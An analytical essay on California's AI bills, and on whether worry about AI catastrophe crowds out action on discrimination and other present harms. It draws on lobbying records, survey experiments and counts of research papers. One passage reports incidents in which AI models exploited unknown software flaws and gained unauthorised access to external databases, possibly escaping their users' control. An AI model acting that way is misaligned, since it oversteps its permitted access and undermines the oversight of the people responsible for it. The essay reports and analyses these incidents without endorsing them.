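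Lobbying probably mattered more. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the technology industry's concerns helped stop AB 1018 that year. The industry had also fought SB 1047, so its opposition alone can't explain why the anti-discrimination bills did worse than the AI safety bills. But the anti-discrimination bills also had many opponents outside the industry. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against AB 2930, as did nearly 100 companies from other industries, including the drugmaker Pfizer and the dating app Bumble. Almost 80 businesses and groups, including hospitals and credit unions, opposed AB 1018, while SB 53 had nine listed opponents.

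Much of that difference comes from whom the bills regulate. A law on automated decisions has to cover not just a few AI developers but also deployers, including hospitals, banks, employers and the government. The state's courts objected too. In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), the Judicial Council of California supported the aim of keeping humans responsible for decisions but opposed AB 1018 unless legislators amended it. Such a bill would be harder to pass than SB 53 even if nobody had worried about an AI catastrophe.

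Critics also argue that a celebrated safety law gives politicians cover. Newsom could sign SB 53, be praised for standing up to the AI industry, and then veto SB 7 with less political damage. No governor would state such a motive in a veto message, so his silence about it proves little. But he did cite the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions in the message, which gave him a different kind of cover. AB 2930 had met a similar problem, since the committee had narrowed it to the subject that other agencies were already handling. In both cases, politicians could point to another measure on the same harm without needing a law about bioweapons or cyberattacks.

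The idea that SB 53 gave Newsom cover does not easily explain why he signed SB 947 a year later, when SB 53 was in force and he could have pointed to it instead. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions gave him nine AI bills and told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. Seven of the nine became law, including SB 947 and AB 1883, which restricts the use of AI to read workers' emotions or collect data from their brains. Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, counts both among the year's victories. Newsom seems to have responded to organised pressure, and rejected job applicants have no union to put pressure on him.

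SB 53 may have had a smaller, less visible effect on AB 1018 by leaving Newsom's staff less time to negotiate it in September 2025. Bauer-Kahan did say that she needed more time with his office. But she then had eleven months in which SB 53 was already law, and AB 1018 still failed, even in a weaker form.

Legislators also acted on other present harms in the year they passed SB 53. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists 28 bills under artificial intelligence for 2025, and ten became law, including measures on deepfake pornography, companion chatbots and AI-written police reports. None of the four bills on automated decisions about people, or on bias in those decisions, became law. This is only weak evidence that these bills did unusually badly, because if the ten had been picked at random from the 28, all four would still have failed about one time in seven.

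### Colorado and the federal government

Colorado offers a rough comparison, because it passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and had no law like SB 53. The Colorado act requires developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. In 2025, StateScoop reported, legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026 after businesses complained about the burden of complying. The law therefore met resistance and was delayed even though no frontier model law was competing with it. The delay alone doesn't show whether the law took effect on the new date or in what form.

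Federal action could strip states of their rules on AI discrimination but leave their rules on catastrophic risk, the result that critics of SB 53 would find hardest to accept. The main attempts to override state AI laws in 2025 would not have done that. One was a long moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove from a budget bill. It would have threatened both SB 53 and Colorado's act, with an exception for general laws that treat AI like any other technology.

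In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and White House officials to draft a federal law overriding them. The order criticised Colorado's act by name, but frontier model laws had no special protection either, because the exceptions listed for the proposed federal law covered subjects such as child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. The administration still favoured light regulation in September 2026, when, as WilmerHale notes, AI executives met Trump to endorse industry self-regulation.

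A federal law similar to that order could override both SB 53 and SB 947. The Fair Employment and Housing Act would be much less likely to be overridden if Congress again made an exception for general laws, because it applies equally to biased managers and biased software.

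## Whether concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms

The record in Sacramento only weakly supports the crowding-out claim, but the claim is older than SB 53 and applies well beyond one legislature. It grew out of a dispute between two overlapping communities of researchers and campaigners. People in AI ethics mostly work on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, while people in AI safety mostly work on severe risks from more advanced systems. Many in AI ethics think AI safety takes attention and money needed to address present harms.

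### The dispute in 2023

The disagreement became a public quarrel in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. It had more than 27,000 signatures by early May. The letter warned of "loss of control of our civilization", though it also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs. As part of its evidence that AI posed profound risks, it cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

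The four did not welcome the citation. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that AI's harms were "real and present" and came from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they issued the reply on 31 March and agreed with some of the letter's proposals. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

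The two camps partly overlapped. Marcus signed the letter, and so did Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, where Ayrapetyan later worked. SB 53 requires transparency, which is part of what "Stochastic Parrots" asked for, although the law deals with different harms.

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, took up the argument in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she attended a British government summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she noted that people call AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons "existential" because they could endanger humanity. She then asked whether it is not existential for an old man when he loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a family when a young father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition.

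Ayrapetyan quoted these questions in 2024 to argue for a law on automated decisions. But just before asking them, Harris had said that the catastrophic threats were profound and demanded global action, and she wanted AI safety to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Her questions are a good reply to anyone who thinks present harms are minor, but they don't help much with dividing a limited budget, because they show that both kinds of harm matter without comparing them.

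### The best case for each side

One argument for putting present harms first is that people already know about them. In Scientific American in 2023, Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care among AI's existing dangers, and called these the real threat. Money spent on such problems helps identifiable people, and researchers can check whether the spending worked.

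Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of doom is itself harmful. It said that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also said that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) go further and argue that whether a harm counts as a "catastrophe" or mere "bias" depends on who suffers it rather than how severe it is, and that harm to Black people is treated as bias. Unusually among critics, they apply this argument to SB 53, citing its signing as part of a political shift towards catastrophic risk. The earlier example of a $2 billion loss to rejected applicants fits their description. But legislators could also have singled out sudden disasters because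 nobody has time to correct them, which is a less troubling reason.

That reason is central to the case for AI safety. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would kill a million people amounts to a thousand expected deaths. Courts can at least try to compensate a rejected applicant, but they cannot reverse an epidemic. Critics can answer that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and that compensation is worth little to applicants who never learn why they were rejected.

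### The premises of the crowding-out claim

The claim needs several things to be true at once, and each calls for different evidence.

| Premise | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Attention is limited | People, newsrooms or committees drop one AI issue when they take up another |
| Talk of catastrophe takes a large share of it | Counts of articles, grants, research papers or hearings |
| Present harms therefore get less | Attention to present harms falls below what it would otherwise have been |
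| Policy follows attention | Laws and budgets change after attention moves |

The premise that present harms get less attention is the hardest to test. Interest in AI as a whole grew enormously after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so news coverage of biased hiring software could have doubled and still been lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction. That talk could also have increased the coverage, if people who became interested in AI because of it went on to read about bias.

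In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues examined the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. They listed four effects that critics attribute to such talk: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy discussions, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians writing laws about future AI. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They thought, for example, that the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment. They concluded that the claim was "largely unsupported", but accepted that some trade-offs are possible.

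Later events have weakened the paper's political evidence. The paper cites Newsom's decisions in 2024 to sign bills on deepfakes and veto SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7, which by the same reasoning would have favoured the critics. In 2026 he signed SB 947, which would have favoured the paper's position again. One governor's signatures are a poor test of a claim about attention. Risto Uuk, the second author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper shows more convincingly that critics haven't proved their case than that they are wrong.

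### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

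Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

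The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the many hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
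| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk, and in the first study they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. The perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, which supports the critics, but the fall narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a small increase instead, and its p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points. That is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42.

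People also rated AI as both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about equal impact.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs, but they are much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants could give every risk the top rating, whereas a committee chair has a fixed number of hearing days and a foundation has a fixed budget. The experiments also compared people who read the headlines with people who read nothing, but an editor who runs a story about extinction may leave out one about a biased hiring tool. And participants read the headlines only once, so the experiments cannot show what years of such coverage would do.

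*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating the result as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

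The experiments also cast doubt on the premise that policy follows attention. If legislators simply followed public concern, California would have passed a law on biased automated decisions before one on catastrophic risk. Either legislators respond to something besides public opinion, or opponents can defeat a bill that addresses a widespread concern, as seems to have happened with AB 1018.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about harms closer to home, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health. Their argument, which draws on earlier research and a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, is another reason to doubt that talk of extinction has captured the public. But their examples don't include discrimination, so campaigners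 who took this advice might still say little about it.

### Research, money and news coverage

Research papers better show how an institution divides its attention. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences based on their titles and abstracts. They found that safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, while ethics papers rose from 318 (about 5%) to 1,213 (6%).

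Ethics research therefore grew alongside safety research. At the general conferences on machine learning and language, however, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. The number of papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69, but they remained a small part of ethics research, and more than half of them appeared at three specialist conferences. These counts don't show how many researchers would have studied discrimination if AI safety had not become fashionable.

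A safety paper is not necessarily about catastrophe. Most of the 2,182 that Silva and Oduro counted over the six years are about how models work internally, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 are mainly about biological risks, dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or ways to control them. Some of the other work may help to prevent disasters, but much of it could also help explain why a model scores women's résumés lower than men's.

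In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped co-authorship among researchers who had written at least two. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

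The divide is real but less stark than some of their language suggests. By their own classification, 51% of the authors they mapped had work that matched search terms from both fields. They also stress how few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was 86.4% with random labels, so most of that concentration would exist in any network of this shape.

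Researchers who never write papers together may or may not compete for money, since they may apply to the same foundations or to entirely different ones. There is little evidence about funding. In her London speech, Harris announced that ten philanthropies had committed $200 million to aims that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. This large pledge for present harms came during a week devoted to AI safety, but it does not show how funding has been balanced since. On news coverage, Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support their remark that alarmist stories about AI often draw on existential themes. That supports the premise that catastrophe gets a good deal of attention, but it does not show that other stories got less coverage as a result.

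Researchers could now run a better test of crowding out in politics. They could look at hearings and votes on AI discrimination in New York and Illinois before and after those states passed their own versions of SB 53, and compare them with hearings and votes in states that never took up a frontier model bill.

### Are the catastrophic risks still speculative?

Lofgren called the risks behind SB 1047 "hypothetical" in 2024, and the critics' case depends partly on that claim, which is harder to defend now. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes risks that used to be hypothetical as "serious, documented concerns". Its examples are models that found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and models that gained unauthorised access to external databases. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to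 OpenAI, which gives people who think the industry profits from talk of powerful AI a reason to distrust the report. But those moves are a weaker reason to dismiss a break-in that has already happened than to dismiss a forecast.

These incidents are clearer evidence of the cyberattack danger than of any other danger listed in SB 53. They show that models can do what an attack requires, although the law counts an attack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. They may also be evidence that a model can evade its developer's or user's control, depending on whether anyone told the model to enter the database. If someone did, the incident was misuse; otherwise, the model was at least briefly out of control.

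The incidents are not evidence about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used an AI system for designing medicines to propose possible chemical weapons. The demonstration showed a capability but produced no weapon, and it used a specialised tool, not a general-purpose frontier model. The incidents also don't show a model committing murder, assault or extortion. The Carnegie report's summary doesn't link any of them to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, so a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 describes remains a prediction.

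The critics were right that no such disaster had occurred, but AI models now clearly have some of the abilities that could cause one. These abilities also blur the line between present and catastrophic harms. If a model attacked a hospital's computers and a dozen patients were seriously injured, that would be a present harm, but it would fall below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people.

### Attempts to join the two agendas

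Some researchers reject the choice between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse, so reducing those harms also protects humanity's future. The pause letter cited their paper alongside "Stochastic Parrots". In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, former Biden administration official Alondra Nelson quotes a working group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and "uncertain hazards".

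*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, draws on older safety research in areas such as aircraft, medicines and the internet. Safety work in those fields covers ordinary faults as well as disasters. If AI safety worked the same way, it would treat a hiring tool that wrongly rejects older applicants as an unsafe product.

Combining work on safety and bias has practical advantages. Silva and Oduro cite studies which found that toxic-language filters, and some of the training meant to make models behave well, disadvantage speakers of African American English. A safety team that never tests for bias can therefore cause discrimination while trying to prevent harm. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests that would require a model both to resist misuse and to treat groups fairly. Two companies already address discrimination in the documents that explain how they manage severe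 risks. Under Nvidia's, cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" go to an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. SB 53 does not require companies to cover discrimination in this way, but these examples show that one document can address it alongside severe risks.

The objection to a shared label is that it can hide who gets the money. Suppose a foundation combines its grants for AI ethics and AI safety into a $10 million programme for "safe AI", and its reviewers spend $9.5 million on preventing misuse. The foundation can truthfully say the programme covers discrimination, but the people who used to apply for the ethics grants no longer have a separate budget to defend. Legislators could divide committee time in the same way. Silva and Oduro have a similar worry, and warn against absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms".

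Their data give them some reason to worry. Their study's category for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness is defined to include biased and unfair outputs, but race is not a central or substantial topic in any of the 91 papers in that category. Funders who want to join the two fields could guard against this by publishing their spending on discrimination separately.
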